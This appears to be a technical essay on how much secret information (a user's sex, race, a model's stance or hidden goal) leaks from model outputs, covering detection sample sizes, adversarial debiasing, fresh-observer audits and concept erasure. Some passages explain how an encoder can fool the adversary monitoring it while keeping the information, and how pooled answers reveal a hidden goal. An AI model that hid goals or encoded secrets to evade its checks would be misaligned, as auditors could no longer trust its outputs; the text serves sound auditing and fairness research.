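Halving the observer's lead over chance quadruples the number of answers needed to reach a given accuracy. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that the number of independent samples needed grows as 1/TV². They were replying to an argument that nobody could reliably detect AI text once it came close to human text. They answered that this may be true for a single post, but a social media account has many posts, and any difference becomes detectable with enough of them.

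For a model that gives millions of answers, limiting what each answer reveals therefore does almost nothing to protect the model's own stance. Every user gets evidence about the same stance, and users can pool that evidence. To keep an observer with a million independent answers from guessing the stance with more than 52% accuracy, the developer would have to limit accuracy from each answer to about 50.0025%. A user's sex is less exposed, because only replies to that user can be pooled. Pooling also helps an auditor look for a hidden goal, since a slight preference for one brand of headphones may be undetectable in one recommendation but clear in 10,000.

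Real answers are rarely independent. An observer learns little more from asking ten rewordings of one question about rent control than from asking it once. If the observer's successes on any two answers have a correlation of 0.01, 2,500 answers are equivalent to about 96 independent ones under the usual formula for clustered samples, and voting gives the observer about 65% accuracy instead of 98%. No number of such answers is equivalent to more than 100 independent ones. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for texts that come in related clusters, and the number of texts required rises with the size of the clusters and the correlation within them. An observer can avoid much of this problem by asking about many unrelated topics.

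Dependence can also increase leakage. In the "Sure" and "Certainly" example, an observer can learn everything from how the opening and ending relate, but nothing from either alone. A model could spread such a pattern over separate answers, and a test that scored the answers one by one would miss it. So a developer can't assume that correlated answers are safer, and has to test observers on whole batches as large as real observers could collect.

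### Why no single answer can break the constraint

Computer security researchers were working on this problem by 1982, when *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer) defined a property called noninterference. One group of users on a shared computer does not interfere with a second group if deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands never changes the output the second group sees. For the salary advice, the equivalent test is to remove everything that indicates the user's sex, send the request again, and check whether the advice changes.

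Reading one output is not enough to check noninterference, because the property depends on what the output would have been if the secret input had been different. Goguen and Meseguer also said that their approach did not cover forbidden facts that somebody infers, logically or statistically, from information they are allowed to have. An inference constraint has to deal with those facts through *R* and *K*.

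Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, showed how such requirements differ from ordinary rules. A system satisfies an ordinary rule, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", if each run satisfies it separately, so one bad run refutes it. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs. Two runs are enough to refute some hyperproperties. For example, if two runs of a program with no randomness look the same to the public at the start but different at the end, something secret caused the difference. No finite number of runs can refute certain others. For example, if a system's average response time must stay under a second, later fast runs can always make up for slow ones.

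If a chatbot always returns its most probable reply, and its replies to a woman and a man differ when only the name has changed, that one pair refutes the claim that the name has no effect. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two replies could differ even if the name made no difference, and the requirement must apply to the probabilities of replies. An auditor who can read the model's probability for each next word can still refute exact independence with one pair of requests, but an auditor who sees only text needs many replies to each request. If the constraint allows some leakage, even exact probabilities for one pair are not enough to show a violation, because ε limits an average over all the requests that users send.

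The same reasoning applies to a single answer that seems to reveal the secret. An observer can be certain of the secret from one text only if that text is impossible under the other value, and reading the text can't establish that. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of V-information for individual cases, which is negative when an observer would have done better to ignore the text. V-information averages over these cases, so a model with low leakage may still give some very suggestive answers, provided that others mislead the observer by about as much.

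### Grading one answer at a time

A reward model, the program that scores responses during training, usually grades one answer at a time. It can give a low score to an answer that argues openly for one party. But grading answers individually won't catch a chatbot that adds "critics disagree" mostly on one side of an issue, because each answer is acceptable with or without the phrase.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, describe the same difficulty in GPT-2, an early language model. They distinguish a pointwise constraint, such as "every text is about sports", from a distributional one, such as "half the texts mention a female character". A fixed reward for mentioning a female character favors texts that mention one every time, and no single text is evidence that the share is wrong.

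Their solution looks for the distribution closest to the original model's that has the right averages. It turns out to have a simple form:

$$p(x)\;\propto\;a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the original model's probability for text *x*, φ(*x*) is 1 if the text mentions a female character and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight. Each text gets its own score, λφ(*x*), but Khalifa and colleagues had to sample a large batch of texts and measure the share that mentioned a female character to find the λ that makes that share 50%.

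A grader that scores each answer on its own can enforce an inference constraint only crudely, by removing the variation between answers. If the chatbot never writes "critics disagree", or always does, an observer learns nothing from the phrase. But a fixed rule makes some answers worse, because the phrase is sometimes worth adding, and it works only for patterns the developer has already thought of. Otherwise the grader has to score answers in relation to each other, for instance by comparing replies to paired prompts.

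Training can even break a constraint that the model satisfied before. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the system is restricted to the third option, it still gives only outputs that the original could have given, but it now reveals the secret every time. A developer also narrows a set of permitted outputs by having a chatbot write several acceptable answers and training it towards the ones that graders prefer. If the graders' preferences vary with the user's sex, the chatbot's choice among acceptable answers can reveal the user's sex.

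### What a test can establish

Since a constraint concerns the whole distribution, the size of the test matters. Suppose a classifier guesses a secret with two equally common values, and its true accuracy is near 50%. To measure that accuracy to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, a tester needs

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.01^2}\approx 9{,}600$$

test cases. Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors that a 95% interval extends on each side. A margin of half a point takes four times as many cases. If 80% of the cases come from one group, measuring balanced accuracy to within a point takes about 15,000, because the smaller group's accuracy is harder to pin down. All of these must be independent cases that played no part in training the classifier, so ten replies to one request don't count as ten.

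A small test is unlikely to detect a small leak. With 400 cases and the usual 5% significance level, a tester would detect a leak from a classifier with a true accuracy of 52% only about one time in five. No realistic test could check the 50.0025% limit for the model with a million answers, because measuring accuracy to within 0.0025 percentage points would take about 1.5 billion cases.

Even a very large test measures only the classifier that the tester trained, so its result is a lower bound on leakage. If the classifier scores 56%, the best observer does at least that well, apart from sampling error. The best observer may do much better even when the classifier scores 50%.

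More data does not remove the problem. Cherubin and colleagues study learning methods that are certain to approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows without limit, but none of these methods can guarantee its accuracy for a particular finite number of examples. By the "no free lunch" theorem, all learning methods, including random guessing, do equally well on outputs they haven't seen when averaged over all possible ways secrets might affect outputs, so a method succeeds only when its assumptions fit the system.

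In experiments by Cherubin and colleagues, the number of examples needed depended heavily on how well the method suited the system. For one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, counting how often each secret produced each output took about 35,000 examples to give a stable estimate. Guessing the secret from the most similar earlier output took 333. On a system built to mislead the second method, counting needed fewer examples, so they recommend running several methods. Counting would be useless on a chatbot's replies because almost every long reply is unique. With no earlier examples of a reply to count, the tester would report no leakage, however much there was.

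Results from Chakraborty and colleagues probably illustrate how much a weak classifier can miss. They measured a simple detector by the chance that it ranks a random AI text above a random human one. The detector scored 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. Under standard bell-curve assumptions, a second independent text should lift an ideal observer from 0.73 to only about 0.81, so most of the improvement probably came from evidence that the detector had missed in the single texts.

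A negative result is stronger when the constraint covers only a simple class of observers. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a class of limited complexity, an estimate of V-information from *N* examples is close to the true value, with an error that typically shrinks as 1/√*N*. If the class contains only linear classifiers, the tester can also be confident of having found the best one, so a failure is almost conclusive evidence that no linear classifier would succeed.

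Measuring how much one class of observer can learn does not establish how much other classes can learn. Using three datasets common in fairness research, Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network. That type usually recovered little information about the attribute, but other types of network recovered more.

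## Training a model against an observer

A classifier that measures leakage can also help reduce it if the developer trains the model to make the classifier fail, a method called adversarial debiasing. Later papers usually cite the version in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), and researchers still build on it. For example, *FairITR* (2026) uses it for programs that choose a treatment for each person.

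### Two models with opposite aims

The method uses two models. In the loan example, the predictor takes an application and returns a score, the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The adversary predicts the applicant's group from that score alone. Each model has a loss, a number that increases as its predictions get worse. The predictor's loss is $L_P$ and the adversary's is $L_A$.

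Both models learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) increased slightly, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The predictor scores a batch of applications.
2. The adversary guesses each applicant's group from the score.
3. The adversary's weights, *U*, take a small step that lowers $L_A$.
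4. The predictor's weights, *W*, take a small step intended to lower $L_P$ and raise $L_A$.

The adversary has to take the predictor's score as input rather than its yes-or-no decision. A tiny change in a weight rarely flips a decision, so decisions alone would provide no gradient for training the predictor.

Many implementations do the last step with a gradient-reversal layer, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in 2015. The layer sits between the predictor and the adversary and passes values forward unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradients of the adversary's loss by −λ, so the predictor's weights move to raise $L_A$ while the adversary's weights still move to lower it. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), the adversary has no effect when the reversal strength is zero, and higher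 settings put more pressure on the model to drop demographic information.

### The projection term

With gradient reversal, the predictor steps against $\nabla_W L_P-\lambda\nabla_W L_A$, and the two parts can conflict. Suppose an applicant's zip code helps to predict repayment and also reveals the applicant's group. The first part makes the predictor rely on the zip code more, and the second makes it rely on the zip code less. If the first part is larger, the step helps the adversary. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by subtracting another term:

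$$\nabla_W L_P-\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P-\alpha\nabla_W L_A$$

The middle term is a projection, the component of the predictor's gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Write *g* for the gradient of $L_P$ and *h* for the gradient of $L_A$. A small step of size η then changes the adversary's loss by about

$$-\eta\,h\cdot(g-\mathrm{proj}_h g-\alpha h)=\eta\alpha\lVert h\rVert^2$$

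which is never negative, because *h*·*g* and *h*·proj<sub>*h*</sub>*g* are equal and cancel. For example, take a predictor with two weights, *g* = (2, 3), *h* = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection, the step lowers the adversary's loss by η. With it, the step raises the adversary's loss by η, and the predictor's own loss still falls, by 7η instead of 11η. The last term is needed too. Without it, nothing would push the predictor to hurt the adversary, and the randomness of training on small batches would probably end up helping it.

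Zhang and colleagues also built an artificial example in which the predictor receives a secret bit *r* and a measurement *u* that tends to be higher when *r* is 1. Ordinary training gave both inputs a weight of about 0.7. Deleting *r* would still have left the score dependent on it, because *u* carries information about *r*. Adversarial training gave *u* a weight of 0.6 and *r* a weight of −0.6. The predictor therefore uses the secret to subtract its effect on *u*, which makes the score independent of the secret.

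### Switching from independence to separation

The adversary's inputs determine which constraint the training targets. If the adversary receives only the score, the target is independence. If it also receives the true answer *R*, the score helps it only by revealing something about the group that *R* does not, so training pushes towards separation. A developer who wants equal treatment only among people who would repay can train the adversary on those people alone.

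Zhang and colleagues prove that these targets are correct. The lowest average loss an adversary can reach when it sees only the score *Y* is the conditional entropy *H*(*S* | *Y*). If the best possible adversary still has a loss of *H*(*S*), the score contains no information about *S*, so independence holds. The same argument with *R* added gives separation. The proof requires the best possible adversary. A separate proof about where training ends up makes assumptions that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge neural networks usually don't meet.

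The separation version was tested on Adult, a dataset of US census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the secret is the person's sex.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False-negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences between women and men were not statistically significant, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. The predictions were still not independent of sex, as should be the case when more men than women have high incomes. After training, the model predicted a high income for 11.8% of women and 21.9% of men, so an observer who saw only the predictions could guess a person's sex with 55% balanced accuracy. The observer could have reached 58.6% before training, and 59.5% if the predictions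 had been perfectly accurate.

### Where the method works

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, tested the independence version against attackers who see a model's predictions and try to infer a secret, each person's race or sex. They prove that an attacker's best balanced accuracy is one half exactly when the scores are independent of the secret. For yes-or-no decisions, their limit on the attacker is the total variation formula from the last section. They also prove that separation holds attackers to one half only if the true answer is unrelated to the secret or the model's predictions are useless.

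Their experiments used data on incomes, reoffending, medical visits and photographs of faces. Before adversarial training, their attack inferred sex with a balanced accuracy of 68% from the income predictions and 79% from predictions of whether the person in a photograph was over 35. Afterwards, the attack's balanced accuracy was close to 50% on all four datasets, but the models were also significantly less accurate. The attackers learned from separate data after the model was finished, so this is evidence that little leakage remained.

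About 90% of the people in the income data are white, and an earlier type of attack had a balanced accuracy of only 50% for race, no better than chance, even on a model with no protection. Aalmoes and colleagues raised this to 61% by changing how confident the attacker had to be before guessing the larger group. An auditor who used the earlier attack would have missed the leak.

Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, use the method for statistics. Researchers often estimate forest cover from satellite images and then study how roads affect it. If the image model underestimates forest near roads, the study will blame roads for deforestation that never happened. In a simple regression, the resulting bias is

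$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\nu,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where ν is the image model's error and *X* records the presence of a road. So Sanford and colleagues train the image model against an adversary that guesses *X* from the errors. In a simulation where roads had no effect, an ordinary model produced a significant negative effect, while estimates from the adversarial model centred on zero. On real data from West Africa, the method recovered the relationship between roads and forest that hand-labelled images gave.

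Both successes involve a small class of observers. An observer who sees one yes-or-no decision has only four ways to guess which of two groups a person belongs to: always name the first group, always name the second, follow the decision, or reverse it. A single score allows more strategies, but a few good attackers can cover most of them. In the forest study, the only observer that matters is the researcher's regression, and the adversary can be that same regression. Text, or the hundreds of numbers inside a language model, can encode a secret in far more ways than a tester could try.

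### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried the method on such a representation. They trained an encoder, a network that turns a tweet into a list of numbers. A small classifier used those numbers to predict either whether the tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The secret was the tweet author's race, gender or age group. The race labels came from an earlier program that used location and wording, so they really track dialect. Every dataset had equal numbers in each group, so chance accuracy was 50%. Neither task had a built-in connection to the secret.

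Without adversarial training, a classifier could recover race from the sentiment encoder's representations with 64.5% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then attached an adversary through a gradient-reversal layer and trained the encoder again. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Anyone watching the training would have concluded that the encoder no longer contained information about race.

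They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output. This was a fresh observer, meaning one that plays no part in training the model and learns to find the secret only after the model is finished. It had the same architecture as the adversary, and they trained and tested it on the same tweets, yet it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, a fresh observer reached 59.7%. The results were similar for the other secrets, although the adversary had ended near 50% each time:

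| Task | Secret | Fresh observer, no adversarial training | Fresh observer, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Training removed some information. The observer's lead over chance fell by more than half for race in the sentiment task, but by only about a sixth for gender.

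Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways. Making it larger did not help with race. For age, an adversary with 500 hidden units reduced the fresh observer's accuracy to 54.3%, but one with 5,000 raised it to 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. Giving the adversary more weight helped with gender and age, but too much weight stopped the sentiment classifier from learning anything. Using five adversaries at once reduced the observer's accuracy on race to 54.8%, the best result for that secret, compared with 57.4% for two. With ten, the model could not learn the main task. No setting worked best in every case, none removed all the information, and combining them gave no further improvement.

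### Beating one observer

The fresh observer had the same architecture as the adversary, so the adversary did not fail because its network was too small to represent the pattern. Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder had removed the information only from the tweets it was trained on. They trained fresh observers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy should have been near 50% if the encoder had removed the information from those tweets, but it ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%.

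The most likely cause is that the encoder learns to beat only the adversary it trains against. An inference constraint concerns the best possible observer, whose loss is the minimum of $L_A(W,U)$ over all weights *U*, but each training step uses only the adversary's current weights. The encoder can therefore raise the adversary's loss either by removing the information or by encoding it in a way those weights can't decode. Suppose the encoder gives one group positive numbers and the other negative numbers, and the adversary has learned to tell the groups apart by sign. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary gets every case wrong, even though all the information is still there. By the time the adversary has learned the new code, the encoder can have changed it again. A real encoder changes more gradually and has many more numbers to use, but the adversary still has to keep up with a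 changing code. A new observer trained on a frozen encoder doesn't have this problem, because the code stays the same.

Updating the adversary more often should help it keep up. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, updated theirs five times in every training step. Their model estimates a mouse's age from the activity of its genes, and the secrets included the animal's sex and the tissue the sample came from. A simple logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about the secrets. Another possible cause, according to Paul and colleagues, is that a secret may be correlated with what the model has to predict. Removing the secret completely would then make the predictions worse, so training settles on a compromise between the two losses. Such a correlation can't be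 the main cause in the tweet experiment, where the groups were balanced within each task.

### The rule for checking

Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted". To check a model, a developer should freeze it, collect outputs for which the secret is known, train classifiers from scratch to predict the secret from those outputs, and test them on cases that neither they nor the model have seen. The highest accuracy these classifiers reach is only a lower bound on leakage.

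*PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that skipping this step can still hide most of a leak. The paper examined six adversarially trained methods that alter motion-sensor recordings to hide a person's gender. It scored classifiers on a scale where 0% means doing as well as always guessing the more common gender and 100% means doing as well as a classifier trained on the original recordings. The adversaries used to train the methods scored between 0% and 18%, while newly trained classifiers scored between 56% and 66%.

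Testing with only one kind of fresh observer can also miss information that another kind would recover. *FairSplit* (2026) separates a representation into a part that should reveal a sensitive attribute and a part that should not. On features from CLIP, an image model, linear probes predicted the attribute from the second part with only 50% to 64% balanced accuracy, but a small neural network recovered it in every setting. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which tests on tweets from the same collection that Elazar and Goldberg used, therefore adds three other kinds of classifier to its main one.

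Some papers still use the adversary trained alongside the model to measure what an observer can infer. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which audits programs that predict students' answers, reports that the adversary's loss ended within 0.005 of its chance level. The paper correctly describes this as evidence about what that adversary could recover, since a newly trained observer might recover more.

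*TrustCLIP* (2026) provides weaker evidence than it appears to, though it is the best recent counterexample. It trains image features against a program that reconstructs the original picture, and finds that two other kinds of reconstruction program also fail. One of these had learned only from unprotected features, and it recovered less than an attacker that had adapted to the protected ones. The other produced poor reconstructions even from unprotected features.

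The rule also applies when the output is text. A gradient can't pass directly through a choice of words, so developers who want to train on finished answers often use reinforcement learning, for example on paired political prompts. The grader that sets the reward then replaces the adversary, and a good score from that grader is no evidence of what other readers can infer.

### Unstable training and its remedies

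Zhang and colleagues described adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy". Their first models for the census data got stuck, often nearer to independence than to separation, until the researchers gradually raised the adversary's weight and shortened the predictor's steps. Partly for this reason, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) avoided adversarial training in *BLIND*. In one version of their method, a classifier predicts the author's group, and training gives less weight to examples where that prediction is confident and correct, without gradient reversal. On the tweet sentiment task, this cut the typical gap in true-positive rates between the groups from 0.27 to 0.12, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.2%.

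Adversarial training still gives inconsistent results. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that adversarial debiasing, used to train models for independence on the Adult data, left a gap in selection rates of 16.3 ± 7.5 percentage points. Two methods that directly penalise a measured difference between the groups' scores left gaps of 1.3 and 2.1 points. The paper proposes one of those two methods, so its adversarial baseline may not have been tuned as carefully, but the large variation fits what others report. Sanford and colleagues write that a single run doesn't always give good results and that an ordinary model is sometimes better. They suspect that adding the adversary makes the gradient less smooth, and they choose the adversary's weight by comparing bias and accuracy on held-out data. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) instead adjusts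 the weight during training and uses a different type of network.

Chen and colleagues use no adversary. Their program replaces each recording or photograph with a real one drawn from a stock of 4,096, using probabilities chosen so that the replacement reveals little about the secret. New classifiers then scored 0% for gender on the motion data and 4.9% on photographs of faces. The replacements also lose other information. In voice recordings, they preserved the spoken digit almost perfectly, but classifiers scored only 46% for accent and 28% for age.

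*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the fresh observer into the procedure. The developer chooses a confidence level and a limit ε on the gap in decision rates between groups. The program trains a representation on part of the data, then trains a separate adversary to infer the secret from it. On held-out data, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the gap that this adversary can produce. If the bound is below ε, the program returns the representation. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". With ε at 0.1 and 95% confidence, for example, an observer's balanced accuracy should be at most 55%, and the procedure should have at most a 5% chance of approving a representation that breaks the limit.

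The proof assumes that the separate adversary is the best possible, but in practice it is only the best one found in training. The stated confidence therefore accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, but not for the chance that a better observer exists. For some simple classes of observer, erasure methods can rule out a better one by editing the representation so that no observer in the class can succeed.

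## Removing the information from a model's internal representation

Concept erasure edits the numbers that represent a text inside a model so that an observer can no longer infer a secret from them. Adversarial training defeats the adversary that the developer trained, but an erasure method can come with a proof that a whole class of observers will fail. Such a proof shows that the representation is guarded against that class, which means no observer in it can predict the secret better than by giving the same answer every time. Most of the proofs cover linear observers, which base their guess on a weighted sum of the numbers.

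### Deleting the gender direction

Early methods worked on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Subtracting the list for "she" from the list for "he" gives a direction, and a word's position along it indicates how male or female its associations are. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed deleting the part of each gender-neutral word's list that lies along such a direction, which removes all the bias measured along that direction.

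Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that Bolukbasi's method left most of the gender bias in place. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations, excluding explicitly gendered words like "mother", and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the deletion. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the gender association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, which is how the bias had been measured, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

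Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let the data choose the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the secret. Its weights form a vector *w*.
2. Subtract from every representation *x* its component along *w*, which is (*w*·*x*/‖*w*‖²)*w*. That classifier now gives the same output for every input.
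3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and continue until none beats always guessing the largest group.

Removing ten learned directions from word embeddings reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as he–she, reduced it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds of removing learned directions, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so an auditor who relied on it would have thought that the gender information was gone.

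Each round also deletes any other information that lies along the direction it removes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection based on the groups' averages hides the information about as well as 35 rounds do, with less change to the other relationships between words.

### Equal averages

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one projection is enough. A representation *X* is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average representation:

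$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid S=a]=\mathbb{E}[X\mid S=b]\qquad\text{for all groups } a \text{ and } b$$

A linear observer's score is *w*·*x* + *b*, so its average over a group depends only on the group's average representation. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing a group's scores with their average never increases the expected loss. If the groups have the same average representation, the observer can therefore give everyone the same score without doing worse. If the averages differ, some linear observer can do better than a constant score. Linear guardedness means that linear observers get zero V-information about the secret.

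Replacing every representation with zeros would also make the averages equal. LEACE is the linear edit that achieves this with the smallest mean squared change:

1. Subtract the overall average from each representation.
2. Whiten the result, which means transforming the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance.
3. Find the component that lies along the difference between the groups' averages in these new coordinates.
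4. Convert that component back to the original coordinates and subtract it from the original representation.

As a formula,

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

where *W* whitens, *P* keeps only the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening.

For example, suppose each representation has two numbers that average zero overall, with variances 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, and only the first number's average differs between groups. Setting the first number to zero would guard the secret, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with the best linear prediction from the second number, which here is the second number itself. This turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (*x*₂, *x*₂), with a mean squared change of 1.

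Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, using BERT, an early language model. A classifier predicted each person's profession, and the information to remove was the person's gender. After the edit, linear classifiers predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men's and women's true-positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had already pointed out a likely reason, which is that a representation can hide gender across all biographies while still revealing it among, say, the nurses.

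Erasing a secret from one layer doesn't stop later layers from making it linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted an eraser at the first layer, passed the edited numbers to the second, fitted another eraser there, and continued through the layers. When they used this method to remove information about each word's part of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. The model evidently relied on the part-of-speech information, and erasing a secret that good answers depend on would likewise make the answers worse.

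### Four points

Suppose half of group A lies at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half of group B lies at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear probe trained in the usual way gives every point a 50% chance of belonging to A. But an observer can identify every point's group by multiplying its two coordinates, because the product is 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B.

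The example also shows that a linear observer can do better than chance even when linear guardedness holds. The rule "guess A if the coordinates add up to more than 1, and otherwise guess B" uses only a weighted sum, yet it is right for all of group B and half of group A, which is 75% accuracy. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers convex losses on the observer's scores, and accuracy is not such a loss. A developer whose constraint limits accuracy therefore has to measure accuracy separately, even for linear observers.

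Real representations also contain nonlinear traces. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models' representations of face photographs, with 85 pairings of a task and an attribute to hide. They scored observers by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random person who has the attribute above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing. On new photographs, linear observers averaged 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

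Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can hide a secret from every nonlinear observer while leaving the rest of the representation intact, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation contains the secret in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to find information that nobody can decode.

### Erasing nonlinear traces

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measured what is lost by protecting a secret against nonlinear observers. Their method, Obliviator, minimizes HSIC, which roughly measures how strongly smooth functions of the representation can correlate with functions of the secret. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the secret are independent.

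Obliviator alternates between two steps. First, it trains a small network to lower the HSIC between the representation and the secret while keeping the representation closely related to its original version and, if labels are available, to the task. Then it re-expresses the result using functions that are informative about the information to be kept but uncorrelated with the secret. The next round starts from this new representation.

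To test the edited representations, Akbari and colleagues trained three neural networks and seven versions of another nonlinear classifier, and reported the highest accuracy of the ten. Obliviator reduced this accuracy to near chance on biographies and on two sets of tweets. With the best earlier method, it remained 12 to 14 percentage points above chance when BERT had been fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance when it had not.

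The loss in task performance depended on how closely the secret was related to the task. In one experiment, the task was to tell whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the secret was the author's race, inferred from dialect. The researchers varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, gave sad tweets the opposite share, and erased information about race until observers could guess it with only 55% accuracy.

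| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Some of this loss is unavoidable if the test tweets have the same imbalance. Zhao and Gordon's bound limits predictions that are independent of race to 70% accuracy on an 80% sample with groups of equal size. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to the skewed sample, which gives a misleading estimate of how race and the representation are related.

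They also tried a single larger network without the alternating steps. Their neural-network observers then guessed gender no better than chance, but one version of the other classifier reached about 80%. When the researchers compressed the representation, the neural-network observers did about as well as that classifier. The uncompressed representation had therefore contained the information, but these observers had not learned to extract it.

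*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses a simpler design. An encoder turns the original representation *X* into an erased one, *Z*, and a decoder tries to reconstruct *X* from *Z* and the secret *S*. Since the decoder receives *S* separately, *Z* has no need to contain it. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between *Z* and *S*. If *Z* is independent of *S*, then

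$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid S)-H(X\mid Z,S)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows both *Z* and *S*. Perfect reconstruction makes this term zero, so *Z* keeps *H*(*X* | *S*) bits, the most that a representation computed from *X* and independent of *S* can hold. For example, if *X* is a random 10-bit number whose first bit is the secret, *Z* can keep the other nine bits.

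The theorem assumes that *X* combines the secret with other content that is statistically independent of it. In biographies this is only roughly true, because profession and gender are related. The paper tests the assumption in a simulation with three hidden quantities, one of which becomes increasingly related to the secret. Observers did no better than chance at inferring the secret throughout. The two unrelated quantities remained almost perfectly intact, while the related one was gradually lost as its relationship to the secret grew stronger. The theorem also describes ideal results that training may not reach.

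On BERT representations of biographies, when erasure had reduced observers' accuracy on gender to about 56% (always guessing "man" gives about 54%), the new method preserved 74% accuracy on profession. Obliviator preserved 56%, or 61% when it was given profession labels. Much of the loss in profession accuracy that Akbari and colleagues had measured therefore came from their method, and a better erasure method could avoid it.

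### What remains within a category

He and colleagues studied a hospital that shares numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The secret is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

Suppose a score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for those without, whether or not they have a tube. If it averages 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for those without, the representation behind it isn't linearly guarded. Lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77 would make these averages equal. But the score would then reveal who has a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. It would also be a worse indicator of a collapsed lung, because patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube would average only 0.23,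 compared with 0 for patients with neither.

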